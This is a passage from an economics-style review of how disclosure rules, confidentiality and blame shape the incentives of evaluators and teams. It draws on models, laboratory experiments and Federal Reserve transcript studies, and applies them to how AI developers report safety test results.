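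Suppose first that the public eventually learns whether the evaluator was right, but not what the evaluator said. If evaluators follow their evidence, the public puts the chance that an evaluator is able at 3/5 after a correct judgement and at 1/3 after a wrong one. (The paper prints 2/5 for the second figure, but its assumptions give 1/3.) Evaluators therefore want to be right, and they are right 5/8 of the time.

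Now suppose the public also sees the judgement, and expects evaluators to follow their evidence:

| Evaluator's judgement | Rating if the model is dangerous | Rating if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Safe | 0 | 1/2 |

Calling the model dangerous is never worse for an evaluator's reputation than calling it safe, and is sometimes better. Evaluators will therefore call the model dangerous even when their evidence points to safety. Because they make the same judgement whatever they find, they are right only half the time, and the public learns nothing about which evaluators are able.

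The example is extreme because ability helps only with dangerous models. If able evaluators could also recognise at least three quarters of safe models, evaluators would still report honestly, and publishing their judgements would help the public identify the good ones. Prat finds that, in general, publishing judgements does harm only when one kind is much better evidence of ability than the other.

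Prat also finds that revealing actions is safer when their consequences are easier to observe, because the fear of being proved wrong deters conformity. An organisation should therefore wait to reveal a decision until people can see how it turned out. Prat notes that the open-government codes of more than 30 countries all allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding.

For an AI developer, this is an argument for keeping evaluators' preliminary opinions, internal debates and individual votes confidential, but not the test results. A log of the model helping with a cyberattack is evidence about the model itself, and the public needs such evidence to tell whether the evaluators' judgements were right. Withholding both the judgements and the evidence would remove the pressure to conform, but also any reputational reward for being right.

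Even a justified promise of confidentiality is hard to keep. Once an expert has acted, the organisation always gains by looking at what the expert did. Prat shows that this gain is largest in the cases where the organisation should have promised not to look. After a serious accident, a developer or regulator will want to know which evaluator called the model safe, and evaluators who foresee this will be guarded from the start.

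Prat's evidence from outside the model is suggestive at best. A 1992 comparison by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues found that US pension funds had lower returns on shares than mutual funds did, although pension fund managers have to explain their strategies to professional clients. Prat's model predicts this, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

### Hazardous details and willingness to test

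Prat separates the argument about experts' incentives from a simpler reason for secrecy, that public information also reaches people who will misuse it. A full record of how a model helped with a cyberattack, for example, might help somebody carry one out.

This justifies withholding the instructions, but rarely the finding. The developer can show each observer only part of the record. For example, it can tell the public that the model gives working help with cyberattacks and give the logs to a regulator. The public cannot check the summary, so it has to trust the regulator.

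A delay may also be enough. Prat mentions a US proposal to make investment funds reveal their holdings more often, but with a lag, usually of 60 days, so that rivals could not profit from copying them. An AI developer could similarly publish the details of a fault after repairing it, though this would not work for a model that anyone can download, because old copies would remain in use.

A more surprising argument for withholding is that it can lead to more testing. Economists have studied this since at least 1985, when Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite published a paper on quality testing that Onuchic and Ramos cite. Suppose the trainers can run a conclusive test at a cost of 0.1, half of all models are sound, and outsiders cannot see whether anyone has run the test.

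If the law requires trainers to publish every result they have, silence means that they did not test, and observers rate them at 0.5. If they test, observers rate them at 1 or 0 with equal probability. Their average rating is still 0.5, and testing lowers their payoff by 0.1, so they don't test.

If teams may hide bad results, observers cannot keep expecting nobody to test. A team that secretly tested would publish a 1 or hide a 0 and keep the rating of 0.5, for an average of 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is more than the 0.5 it would get without testing. Once observers expect everyone to test, they rate silent teams at 0. Testing is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, compared with 0 for not testing, so every team tests and observers can infer that the silent ones failed.

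In this example, the public learns more when results can be hidden than when they must be published. But this advantage disappears if a regulator can require the test as well as the report. It also depends on one team controlling publication. If two teams have to agree before publishing, silence no longer proves that the trainers failed, so observers have no reason to rate them at 0.

### Publishing the finding without the names

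The company can often remove the motive for hiding a result by publishing it without saying who did what. If observers learn that one team did well and the other badly, but not which, they rate each team at 0.5. Both teams then get the same rating from every published result, so they act as one person would and disclose everything under any rule.

In the earlier example with independent results, where effort raises one team's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, unnamed publication compares well with consensus:

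| Policy | Results the public can learn | Incentive to improve one's own result | Incentive to improve a colleague's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral rule, with names | All | 0.25 | 0 |
| Consensus rule, with names | One quarter | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Either rule, without names | All, except who did what | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Leaving out the names gives each team half the credit for any success, whoever achieved it. This motivates both kinds of effort better than consensus does, and the public still learns what the tests found. It also reduces the danger of sabotage that naming contributors creates. But people who work separately try less hard than they would if their own names were on the results. The same is true in most of Yildirim's comparisons of anonymous totals with named outputs.

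Publishing results without names does not reward evaluators for exposing their colleagues' mistakes. Finding a fault raises the evaluators' value from 0 to 1 and lowers the trainers' from 1 to 0, so the shared rating stays at 0.5. The developer would have to reward the search for faults in some other way, such as pay.

*Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) also separates what the public needs to know about a question from what it needs to know about individuals. It models a panel of experts who sign their reports and may have a conflict of interest, such as a financial tie to the company under review. An auditor knows each expert's conflict. After the experts submit their reports, the auditor publishes all the conflicts by name, none of them, or only the number of experts with a conflict in each direction.

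If the experts' reports are held fixed, readers learn as much about the question from the numbers alone as from the full list of names. But the three policies differ in how much they reward experts for following evidence that goes against their interests. In a large panel where almost nobody does this, the reputational reward for doing it is four times as large when conflicts are hidden as when they are named, and five times as large when only the numbers are published.

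Naming the experts who have conflicts works worst because it gives them an excuse. Readers who know that an expert has a tie to the company expect a favourable report and do not take it as a sign of poor ability. Hiding the conflicts removes this excuse. Publishing the number of conflicts on each side works better still, because readers can compare it with the reports. If more experts criticise the company than have a conflict that favours criticism, some of them were probably following the evidence.

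Publishing the numbers does better than secrecy only in panels of at least ten experts. Apart from this limit, the model is encouraging for AI safety, where nobody may ever find out who was right. Without later verification, naming conflicts and hiding them both lose their initial effect on incentives, while publishing the numbers in a large panel keeps three quarters of the reward that secrecy gives when the truth comes out. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove this only for small departures from a panel in which everyone follows their interests.

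The model supports unnamed safety findings only by analogy, because its experts sign their reports and only their conflicts are anonymous. Lukyanov and Salakhov also point out that an auditor cannot make conflicts anonymous if the experts' affiliations reveal them. An AI developer reporting the cyberattack finding has the same difficulty. Omitting names can protect an individual trainer in a large group, but everyone will know that the training team built the model and the evaluation team found the fault. The company would still have to protect the trainers' pay and promotion to remove their reason for a veto.

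## Laboratory experiments on blame and disclosure in groups

A disclosure rule can protect or expose a team member only if observers work out who could have kept a result hidden. Observers in the models do this without error, and economists have tested whether real people do too. In these experiments, students have something to hide and are paid a few dollars or euros according to what others conclude about them. The experimenters assign people to rules at random, so a clear difference in blame between two rules is good evidence that the rules caused it.

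Even one person's silence is hard to interpret. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender with private information could show it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest, whereas unravelling would have led them to show everything. Those who withheld more expected receivers to be more forgiving, and on average these expectations were accurate. Many receivers were too trusting about what they had not seen, unless they played repeatedly and got feedback.

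### A card game with three disclosure rules

Avoyan and Onuchic, in *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*, carried out the direct test of the team-disclosure model, which Onuchic had helped to develop. Their undated draft reports on 224 students who took part at Indiana University in spring 2024. In each round, two group members and an evaluator play a game with four steps:

1. A computer draws one card for member A and one for member B, each numbered from 0 to 10. Each member sees only their own card.
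2. Each member recommends either reporting both cards to the evaluator or reporting neither.
3. The disclosure rule turns the two recommendations into a decision. The evaluator then sees both cards, or a message that the group did not report them.
4. The evaluator guesses both cards and earns more for accurate guesses. Each member earns more when the evaluator's guess about their own card is higher.

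Some groups used the unilateral rule and others the consensus rule. In a third version, A was the leader, and the group followed A's recommendation 99% of the time and B's the other 1%. In a fourth, one person with one card decided alone. Each student kept the same rule and role for all 30 rounds, with new partners each round. Each group version had 20 evaluators, and the individual version had 22.

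The average card is 5, so an evaluator who learns nothing from silence should guess 5. Avoyan and Onuchic measure scepticism by how far the guess falls below that:

scepticism = (5 − guess) / 5.

A score of 0 means the evaluator treats silence as uninformative, and a score of 1 means they assume the worst. The evaluator's guess after silence is the "silence belief" in the theory.

| Who the evaluator is judging | Predicted scepticism | Observed scepticism | Average guess after silence |
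|---|---|---|---|
| Either member, consensus rule | 0.24 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Either member, unilateral rule | 1 | 0.33 | 3.4 |
| Member A, who leads | Close to 1 | 0.43 | 2.8 |
| Member B, when A leads | Close to 0 | 0.21 | 4.0 |
| A person deciding alone | 1 | 0.44 | 2.8 |

Evaluators blamed members more when those members had more power to publish. They were more sceptical under the unilateral rule than under consensus, and more sceptical of a leader than of a member who shared a veto. Both differences were statistically significant.

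The model also predicted that B would get less blame when A led than under consensus. B's average blame was lower when A led (0.21 against 0.25), but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.74). The experiment therefore supports the claim that having power increases a person's blame more strongly than the claim that losing power reduces it.

The score of 0.44 for a person deciding alone is fairly consistent with earlier work. Avoyan and Onuchic calculate that receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues scored 0.55 in the version with repeated feedback, where unravelling went furthest.

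### Blame for members who had no say

When A led, evaluators could infer almost nothing about B from silence, because the computer had drawn the two cards independently, A had not seen B's card, and B's recommendation rarely counted. The best guess about B was still 5, but evaluators guessed 4.0 on average. Avoyan and Onuchic call this "social blame", meaning that evaluators treat people in a group partly as one unit.

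Evaluators made the opposite mistake under the unilateral rule. A group then stayed silent only if both members had recommended silence, and an on-screen message reminded evaluators of this. Each member was as responsible as someone deciding alone, but evaluators scored them at 0.33 instead of 0.44, a significant difference. They held a leader just as responsible as a lone individual. It seems that people divide the blame when two members both choose silence, even though either could have prevented it.

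Evaluators who did not fully understand the rules may account for part of this, if they guessed slightly below average after any silence. Those guesses would be too low for B and too high for nearly everyone else. The predicted scores run from 0 to 1, while the observed ones run only from 0.21 to 0.44. The near-perfect match under consensus could then be partly luck, because 0.24 is the only prediction within the observed range.

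A questionnaire after the game gives some support to this reading. Avoyan and Onuchic asked all participants what they would guess as an evaluator who saw no report, with a $3 bonus at stake. With time to reflect, those who had played evaluators came closer to the theory. Their scepticism fell to 0.09 for a powerless B and rose to 0.51 for a leader. Answers from people who had been group members under the unilateral rule implied a score of about 0.45 for each member, close to the 0.46 from people who had decided alone. They apparently found it easier to see that both members had to choose silence because they had cast the votes themselves.

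The blame that fell on B suggests that if an AI developer's training team alone decides whether to publish results, outsiders may think less of the evaluation team when none appear, even if they know the evaluators had no say.

### What the members chose to hide

As the model predicts, most of the students recommended publication only when their own card was above a cut-off. Avoyan and Onuchic looked at each member's last 20 rounds and allowed up to two inconsistencies. By that standard, 82.5% of members used a cut-off under consensus, 80% when A led, 85% under the unilateral rule and 81.8% when deciding alone.

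Leaders were more willing to publish than members who shared a veto. Among participants who used a cut-off, more than half of the leaders hid nothing above a 4, while nearly half of the members under consensus hid cards up to 5. The difference was clearest among people holding a 4. Avoyan and Onuchic found no reliable difference in behaviour between the consensus and unilateral rules.

Neither side played the leader game well. When a leader stayed silent, evaluators guessed 2.8 on average, so leaders gained by hiding a 1 or a 2 but lost by hiding a 3 or a 4. The evaluators still guessed too high, because the hidden cards average 2 if a leader hides every card up to 4.

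Members who expected higher guesses after silence hid higher cards, as the theory predicts, but the link was weak. The cut-off should rise by one point for every extra point a member expects to receive after silence, but it rose by about a quarter of a point. Some of the shortfall may be due to noise, since each member's expectation was measured by a single questionnaire answer.

The rule can greatly change how often a group publishes even if it barely changes how people vote. If every member hides cards up to 4, a group publishes 79% of its hands under the unilateral rule and 30% under consensus, because publication takes one vote under the first rule and two under the second. Blame changes much less, since moving from the unilateral rule to consensus raised the average guess after silence only from 3.4 to 3.8, when theory predicted a rise from 0 to 3.8. A developer that adopts consensus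 should therefore expect to publish far fewer results and give its staff little extra protection from blame.

These numbers are provisional because the draft covers four of the eight sessions that Avoyan and Onuchic (2024) planned for each version in *Disclosure in Groups*, their public registration of the experiment. They write that they are gathering more data, which could settle whether evaluators blame a powerless member as much as one with a veto.

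The game differs from a career in ways that more sessions would not fix. Students cannot improve the cards, so the experiment cannot test whether withholding failures makes people work harder or help each other, which was the main argument for the consensus rule. The evaluators also knew the rule and that a result existed, unlike most real employers.

### Admitting a mistake to a manager

In the card game, the evaluator can use a report only to make a better guess. In a real team, an early report of a problem also lets someone limit the damage, yet people often stay quiet. *The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026) cites a survey in which more than a quarter of US construction workers said they had failed to report an injury, often because they feared the consequences.

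Sloof and colleagues studied teams in which a manager can act on an admitted mistake but also punish the person who admitted it. The honesty penalty is the extra punishment a person receives for disclosing a mistake instead of hiding it. They expected managers to be angrier when a mistake had lost the team a larger potential gain. If so, workers would hide their mistakes when disclosure was most valuable.

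In their model, a worker's punishment is

(blame weight × share of blame × potential gain lost) − (honesty weight × share of credit × money saved by disclosure).

The two weights are how much the manager cares about each part. A worker's share of the blame is the probability that only this worker made a mistake, plus half the probability that both did. If only one worker discloses, that worker gets all the credit for honesty. If both disclose, they split it.

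This formula discourages a worker from being the only one to disclose a mistake. In their first laboratory experiment, workers made mistakes 51% of the time and hid 34% of them, so a colleague who reported nothing had made a mistake about 26% of the time. The worker who disclosed would therefore take 87% of the blame and the silent colleague 13%. If the manager gives only moderate weight to honesty, disclosure can reduce the team's total punishment but increase the discloser's own.

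Between their two laboratory experiments, Sloof and colleagues tested the link between losses and blame in a simpler setting with only one worker. In an online vignette study, they asked 243 people to imagine managing a small factory with one mechanic. On a good day, the factory earned $600 in one version and $10,000 in the other. In both versions, a servicing mistake reduced earnings to $400 if the mechanic admitted it. If the mechanic hid it, the machine broke down and the factory earned nothing. Participants then chose the mechanic's bonus, knowing that $1,000 was typical.

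| What happened | Average bonus, $600 at stake | Average bonus, $10,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | $1,185 | $1,233 |
| The mechanic admitted a mistake | $874 | $674 |
| The machine broke down and the mechanic admitted nothing | $408 | $377 |

When more was at stake, people blamed the mechanic more and cut the bonus for an admitted mistake by $200. But they never imposed an honesty penalty. Admitting the mistake was worth $466 more than saying nothing when the stakes were low, and $297 more when they were high.

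### The penalty in a team of two workers

The laboratory experiments used real tasks and real money. In the first one, 264 participants formed teams of one manager and two workers, and each round had four steps:

1. Each worker did simple sums and named the colours of words that spelled out other colours, against the clock. The worker then learned privately whether they had made a mistake.
2. A worker who had made a mistake could disclose it to the manager and the colleague, or hide it.
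3. The manager chose between two projects. The ambitious one paid everybody €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed. It failed whenever either worker had made a mistake, and one time in five when neither had. The backup project always paid everybody €4.
4. The manager could take up to €2 in total from the two workers, at no personal cost.

The one-in-five chance of bad luck gives a silent worker some cover, as the possibility that no test exists does in Dye's model.

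Workers hid 34% of their mistakes, which lowered everyone's earnings. About 95% of the time, managers chose the backup project after an admission and the ambitious one after silence. When a team had made a mistake and nobody disclosed it, each person earned €2.17 on average before any punishment, compared with €3.88 when somebody disclosed it.

Managers were more lenient towards teams that disclosed a mistake, taking an average of €0.60 from the two workers together, compared with €0.84 when the ambitious project failed and neither worker had disclosed a mistake. But when only one worker had disclosed a mistake, that worker bore about 85% of the punishment, close to the 87% that the blame formula gives. The worker who disclosed lost €0.54 on average, while a colleague who had also made a mistake but kept quiet lost €0.09, roughly what workers lost after a success.

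On average, a worker who had made a mistake lost €0.18 more by disclosing it than by hiding it. This honesty penalty was statistically significant, and it gives each worker a reason to free ride by leaving the admission to the other. Once one worker has disclosed a mistake, the manager switches to the backup project, so a second admission adds nothing to anyone's earnings and brings more punishment on the person who makes it.

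Sloof and colleagues suspected that the €2 limit had constrained managers and that the gap between €10 and €20 was too small to matter, so they ran a second experiment with a €12 limit and a wider gap.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 264 | 144 |
| Pay for a successful ambitious project | €10 or €20 | €8 or €40 |
| Most a manager could take from the team | €2 | €12 |
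| Share of mistakes that workers hid | 34% | 43% |
| Loss to a worker who alone disclosed | €0.54 | €1.99 |
| Loss to a silent worker whose colleague disclosed | €0.09 | €0.50 |
| Honesty penalty | €0.18 (p = 0.02) | €0.17 (p = 0.77) |

The honesty penalty in the second experiment is almost as large as in the first, but it could easily be due to chance. Punishments varied more under the higher limit, and random rematching left only 12 independent groups of players to compare, so the second experiment does little to confirm the penalty or rule it out. The evidence that managers single out the worker who speaks up is stronger, because the pattern appeared in both experiments. Sloof and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment by Baader and colleagues in which managers could fire workers, and there too managers punished people who disclosed mistakes.

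### Larger losses and lasting teams

With real workers and real money, the larger loss had no detectable effect. In the first experiment, workers hid 33% of their mistakes when success paid €10 and 35% when it paid €20. In the second, they hid 42% when it paid €8 and 44% when it paid €40. The honesty penalty was, if anything, slightly smaller when more was at stake. Sloof and colleagues suggest that managers may see a bigger loss as a worse outcome without thinking the worker more to blame for an honest mistake, but they could not test this because they did not vary workers' intentions.

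Keeping teams together did not reduce hiding either, even though it gives managers a reason to build a reputation for leniency, which should lead workers to disclose more mistakes in later rounds. In the first experiment, some teams stayed the same for ten rounds at a time and others changed every round. Workers hid 36% of their mistakes in the lasting teams and 32% in the changing teams, and the honesty penalty was €0.24 in both.

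About half of managers punished more heavily when a worker disclosed than after a silent failure. Another 35% did the opposite, and 16% never punished anyone. In lasting teams, where workers had time to learn how their manager punished, these differences between managers had no significant effect on how much workers hid.

Over ten rounds, the share of mistakes that workers hid rose from about 30% to about 45%. Like the receivers studied by Jin and colleagues, managers were also not suspicious enough of silence. In the second experiment, when the ambitious project failed and nobody had disclosed anything, managers estimated a 41% chance that a given worker was hiding a mistake, while the true figure was 50%.

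Ten anonymous laboratory rounds are a poor substitute for months in the same office, where a manager can explain a policy and staff can see what happens to the first person who tests it. The null result therefore shows only that keeping people together is not enough by itself.

### Why workers hid mistakes that it paid to disclose

The punishment for honesty was too small to explain why workers hid mistakes. In the first experiment, a worker who admitted a mistake that the colleague would not have admitted gained about €2 from the switch to the backup project and lost a few cents to punishment. Sloof and colleagues calculate that hiding would pay only if the colleague had at least a 93% chance of both making a mistake and disclosing it. The actual chance was about one in three, and workers' estimates were close to that.

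Workers' beliefs about each other are also evidence against free riding. Free riders should disclose less when they expect their colleagues to disclose, but in the second experiment, workers who expected more disclosure from others disclosed more themselves, with a correlation of 0.57. They may have been trying to be fair, or they may have excused their own silence afterwards by saying that everybody did it. *The Honesty Penalty* states in its summary that the wish to avoid blame leads workers to leave disclosure to their colleagues. The punishments do give workers a reason to do this, but the data on beliefs do not show that they did.

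Sloof and colleagues think that workers may have disliked looking incompetent, even in front of strangers. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it fits a 2024 study by Suvorov, van de Ven and Villeval, which found that people will withhold useful information about their own performance from their group if it makes them look bad.

If embarrassment is the main cause, protecting pay and promotion will remove only part of an evaluator's reluctance to report a botched test. Sloof and colleagues recommend that organisations commit in advance to protecting people who report errors, rather than leave it to each manager. Their results make this sensible, but they did not test such a commitment.

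### What committees say about their own decisions

The workers in these experiments decided separately whether to speak. In Renes and Visser's experiment (*Management Science*, July 2025), two people made a decision together, and then outsiders judged how able they were. The experiment follows Visser and Swank's model, in which committees hide their disagreements and favour the unconventional choice because it makes them look well informed.

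The 282 participants in Rotterdam were mostly students of economics or business. In each round, each committee member had a two-thirds chance of receiving reliable information about a project and otherwise received a random signal. Members didn't know which kind they had, but if their two signals conflicted, at least one of them was uninformed. The committee could reject the project and get 0 points, or go ahead and either gain 110 or lose 120, so going ahead after conflicting signals meant a slight loss on average. Evaluators, who did not see the signals or know whether the project was good, then estimated the chance that each member had received reliable information.

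Renes and Visser varied whether members earned points for high ratings and whether members could tell the evaluators how confident they were in the decision, on a five-step scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident".

Concern for reputation did not change what the committees decided. When signals conflicted, committees whose members were paid according to their ratings went ahead about as often as the others. The model had predicted that they would go ahead in a third of these cases and that the others never would. Members without a stake in the ratings seem to have disliked rejecting a project because it meant earning nothing from the decision, and people who described themselves as more willing to take risks were more likely to gamble.

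Members who earned points for ratings chose "very confident" 71% of the time, compared with 28% for members who did not. Expressions of doubt fell from 8% to 3%. Within committees, however, members misreported their signals to each other in fewer than 1% of cases. Only two committees discussed the importance of presenting a united front.

Evaluators gave higher ratings to committees that went ahead, as the model predicted, but members' statements affected the ratings more. When members had no stake in the ratings, those who claimed to be very confident received ratings about 33 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who expressed doubt. When members did have a stake, the gap was about 22 points, so evaluators discounted self-interested confidence but did not ignore it. In the model, evaluators should ignore such claims because every member makes the same one whatever their signals.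 In the experiment, about half of the members varied their statements with their signals, so evaluators were right to give the statements some weight.

Even so, the evaluators learned very little. Renes and Visser measured how much the evaluators' ratings reduced the initial uncertainty about a member's ability. Seeing both signals would have reduced that uncertainty by roughly a tenth.

| | Members had no stake in ratings | Members had a stake in ratings |
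|---|---|---|
| Evaluators saw decisions and statements | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Evaluators saw decisions only | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Letting members comment on their decision helped evaluators more than removing the members' stake in the outcome. Evaluators who saw only decisions also rated members too low, by 4 to 7 points on average. Outsiders would therefore benefit somewhat if an AI developer's safety committee stated its confidence, although a committee that cares about its reputation will usually claim high confidence.

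These findings are not a reason to hold the committee's meetings in public. Renes and Visser cite a 2018 experiment by Fehrler and Hughes in which exposing a committee's discussions made members less willing to share information or change their minds. In Rotterdam, the useful statements came after a private conversation.

The ratings were also a weak form of reputation. The computer drew a new ability for each member every round, so nobody could build up a record as Holmström's workers do, and a bad rating meant losing a few points rather than a job. The evaluators were students about 21 years old, judging strangers for an hour or two. A regulator who reads safety reports for a living might discount easily made claims of confidence more heavily than the students did, or might have learned to trust the people who make them.

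## Field studies of transparency and shared credit

Employers seldom assign disclosure rules at random, so evidence from real careers comes from changes that happened for other reasons. None of the studies below measures how a team's disclosure rule affects its members' effort. The closest is a study of central bankers who learned that the public would eventually be able to read their private discussions. Research on academic economists shows how employers divide credit for joint work. Aviation offers weaker evidence on whether people report more incidents when they are safe from punishment.

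### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed). It has 19 members and meets eight times a year. Staff had made tapes of its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased them. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held typed transcripts of the meetings. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same with future ones.

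Greenspan had opposed publication, warning Congress that it might reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used the surprise to test whether this happened. A transcript published after five years is too old to move financial markets, but it can still show future employers and other economists which members understood the economy. Holmström's model predicts that members will work harder when outsiders can judge them more accurately, but Prat's earlier model predicts that they may say what makes them look competent instead of what they think.

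Both effects should be strongest among newcomers. In the earlier example of Holmström's model, better information raised a newcomer's incentive from 0.2 to 0.5. For someone with 15 earlier results on record, the same improvement raises it only from 0.05 to 0.17, because those results already give outsiders a good estimate of the person's ability.

### How the researchers measured speech

Hansen and colleagues studied the two parts of each meeting that dealt with interest rates. In the first, members described the state of the economy, mostly from material prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

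Some measures were simple counts of each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. For the content, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a program that looks for words that tend to occur together. The analysis had four steps:

1. They removed common words such as "the" and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "prefers" and "preference" counted as the same word.
2. The program sorted the vocabulary into 40 topics. Each topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and the program treats every statement as a mixture of topics.
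3. They calculated how much of each member's speech went to each topic at each meeting. They could then measure how narrow a member's contribution was and how closely it matched the committee's average.
4. To measure conformity, they started from 1,205 cases in which another economist, Ellen Meade, had read the transcripts and recorded whether a member disagreed with Greenspan's proposal. They worked out which topics went with disagreement, and used these to estimate each speaker's probability of not dissenting.

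After the news, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions in the policy discussion, but spoke 30% more words. This looks like a move from conversation to prepared speeches.

The transcripts may not have caused all of the change. After 1993, the Fed began to edit them lightly, which may have removed short interjections. The Fed also changed its other publications. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) reports that the committee first issued public statements after its meetings in February 1994, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* notes that formal procedures for statements and for transcripts both date from 1995.

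### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans, which cancels out anything that affected all members equally, such as a recession. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, for the four years before and after it.

The table shows how much a newcomer changed compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed, as a percentage of the earlier average. The last column repeats the calculation on older meetings, as if the news had come in October 1990. If the method is sound, the differences in that column should be small.

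| Newcomers compared with veterans | After the real news | After the pretend date |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, economic discussion | +48% | +48% |
| Time on data topics, economic discussion | +24% | −18% |
| Numbers used, policy discussion | +78% | −27% |
| Statements made, policy discussion | −34% | −19% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −52% | −24% |
| Concentration on few topics, policy discussion | +9% | −4% |
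| Estimated probability of not dissenting | +3.5% | −0.1% |

All the figures for the real news are statistically significant, and none are for the pretend date. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers prepare more, so they brought more data to the meetings and raised a wider range of topics when describing the economy. It also made them conform more, speaking up less often in the policy discussion, keeping to fewer topics and dissenting less.

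The evidence for preparation is uneven. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose just as much after the pretend date as after the real one, which Hansen and colleagues attribute to chance. The increase in time on data topics in that discussion is no longer statistically significant when they use 70 topics instead of 40. The best evidence is that newcomers used more numbers in the policy discussion after the real date but fewer after the pretend one. Even this does not measure hours of work, since a member who wants to look well prepared can quote more figures without doing more analysis.

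The evidence for conformity has a similar weakness, because the estimated probability of dissent is based on the topics members chose, not on whether they disagreed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's records of disagreement, newcomers again appeared to dissent less, but the difference was not significant. The topic-based difference also lost significance with 70 topics, although its size hardly changed.

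To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence. A member has influence if influential colleagues later talk about the same topics, much as a search engine ranks a web page by the importance of the pages that link to it. Newcomers' influence on the next meeting's policy discussion rose by 1% to 6% compared with veterans', depending on the measure of similarity, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues infer that newcomers had more useful things to say, and that the gain from preparation therefore outweighed the loss from conformity.

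This inference is plausible but uncertain, because newcomers would also score higher if they had become better at guessing what the chairman was about to discuss, which would be another kind of conformity. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

### Other explanations for the change at the Fed

Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, argue that leadership affected the Fed's deliberations more than publishing the transcripts did. They measured the share of sentences in every transcript from 1978 to 2007 that contained words typical of reasoned argument. That share was 14.3% before publication and 18.6% afterward, but the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they controlled for the chairman and economic conditions, publication had no significant effect.

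The two studies can both be right. Gardner and Woolley measure the committee as a whole, and its average could stay the same while newcomers changed relative to veterans. A change in Greenspan's style could explain the newcomers' behaviour if he had begun to treat them differently, but not if it affected everyone equally.

Members may also have moved their disagreements out of the recorded meeting. Greenspan visited the Washington-based governors individually before meetings, and from 1994 to 2013 governors cast only 4 of the committee's 76 dissenting votes. Hansen and colleagues checked for this by leaving out all the governors except Greenspan. The main results became stronger, so private talks with governors are unlikely to account for them.

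*Robust machine learning algorithms for text analysis* (Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit, 2024) examines a problem with topic models. Suppose one word makes up 20% of what people say at a meeting. A topic consisting only of that word may have taken up 20% of the meeting, or a broader topic, in which the word has a 20% share, may have taken up all of it. Both descriptions fit the text equally well, but the second describes a much more narrowly focused meeting. The researcher's starting assumptions therefore affect how focused the meeting appears to be.

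Ke and colleagues reanalysed the Fed transcripts under a wide range of such assumptions. In every case, the topics of whole meetings became more concentrated after 1993, by about a quarter to a third. Some other measures were less robust. Ke and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of newcomers with veterans, which is the part of the original study that tests career concerns.

The Fed study covers only 19 people and one policy change, so it can't establish how large either effect is. It does suggest that a record of who said what can affect newcomers even when nobody will read it for five years. It is less informative about disclosure rules, because members had no vote on whether to release the record of a particular meeting and could not hide a bad one.

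Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing prepared contributions and keeping open discussion private. They point to the Bank of England, whose rate-setters used to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, eight years after each meeting.

### Unequal credit for joint papers

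When a team's results are published without saying who did what, observers have to divide the credit themselves. The models of Yildirim and of Koch and Morgenstern assume that observers do this without prejudice. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2021) tested whether university economics departments divide credit that way.

Economics papers usually list their authors alphabetically, so outsiders cannot tell who contributed most. A few years after hiring a researcher, a university decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post. Sarsons and colleagues collected the career histories of 613 economists, 137 of them women, who came up for tenure at the 35 top-ranked US departments between 1985 and 2014. Departments gave tenure to 73% of the men and 52% of the women.

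They then estimated how much the chance of tenure rose with each additional paper, controlling for journal quality, citations, the researcher's field and the department, among other things.

| One additional paper | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | +9.5 points | +15.5 points |
| Written jointly | +7.4 points | +4.7 points |
| Written only with men | +7.8 points | +1.8 points |
| Written only with women | +8.4 points | +10.4 points |

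Women gained more than men from papers they wrote alone, partly because they started from a lower chance of tenure. They gained much less from papers with men. The estimate for papers women wrote only with other women is imprecise because few women wrote such papers. Sarsons and colleagues attribute about 8.5 points of the 22-point gap in tenure rates to the different treatment of men's and women's papers.

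The figures also show that a man gained almost as much from a joint paper as from one he wrote alone, even when all his co-authors were men. Departments therefore did not divide a fixed amount of credit among co-authors. Perhaps each department assumed that its own candidate had done most of the work. In the theoretical models, an observer would never overestimate every co-author's share at once.

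The main rival explanation, which career histories cannot rule out, is that women did less of the work on papers with men. Sarsons and colleagues checked whether women who had written jointly and failed to get tenure were more productive afterward than similar men, which would suggest that departments had underrated the women. The results were too imprecise to tell.

They therefore ran two experiments in which they knew what each person had contributed. In the first, people took quizzes, and other participants predicted how well each would do on later ones. Some of these observers saw individual scores, while others saw only two people's combined score. Observers who saw a combined score on a stereotypically male subject predicted that the woman would do worse than the man on later quizzes. They gave equal credit on stereotypically female subjects, although women tended to do better on them.

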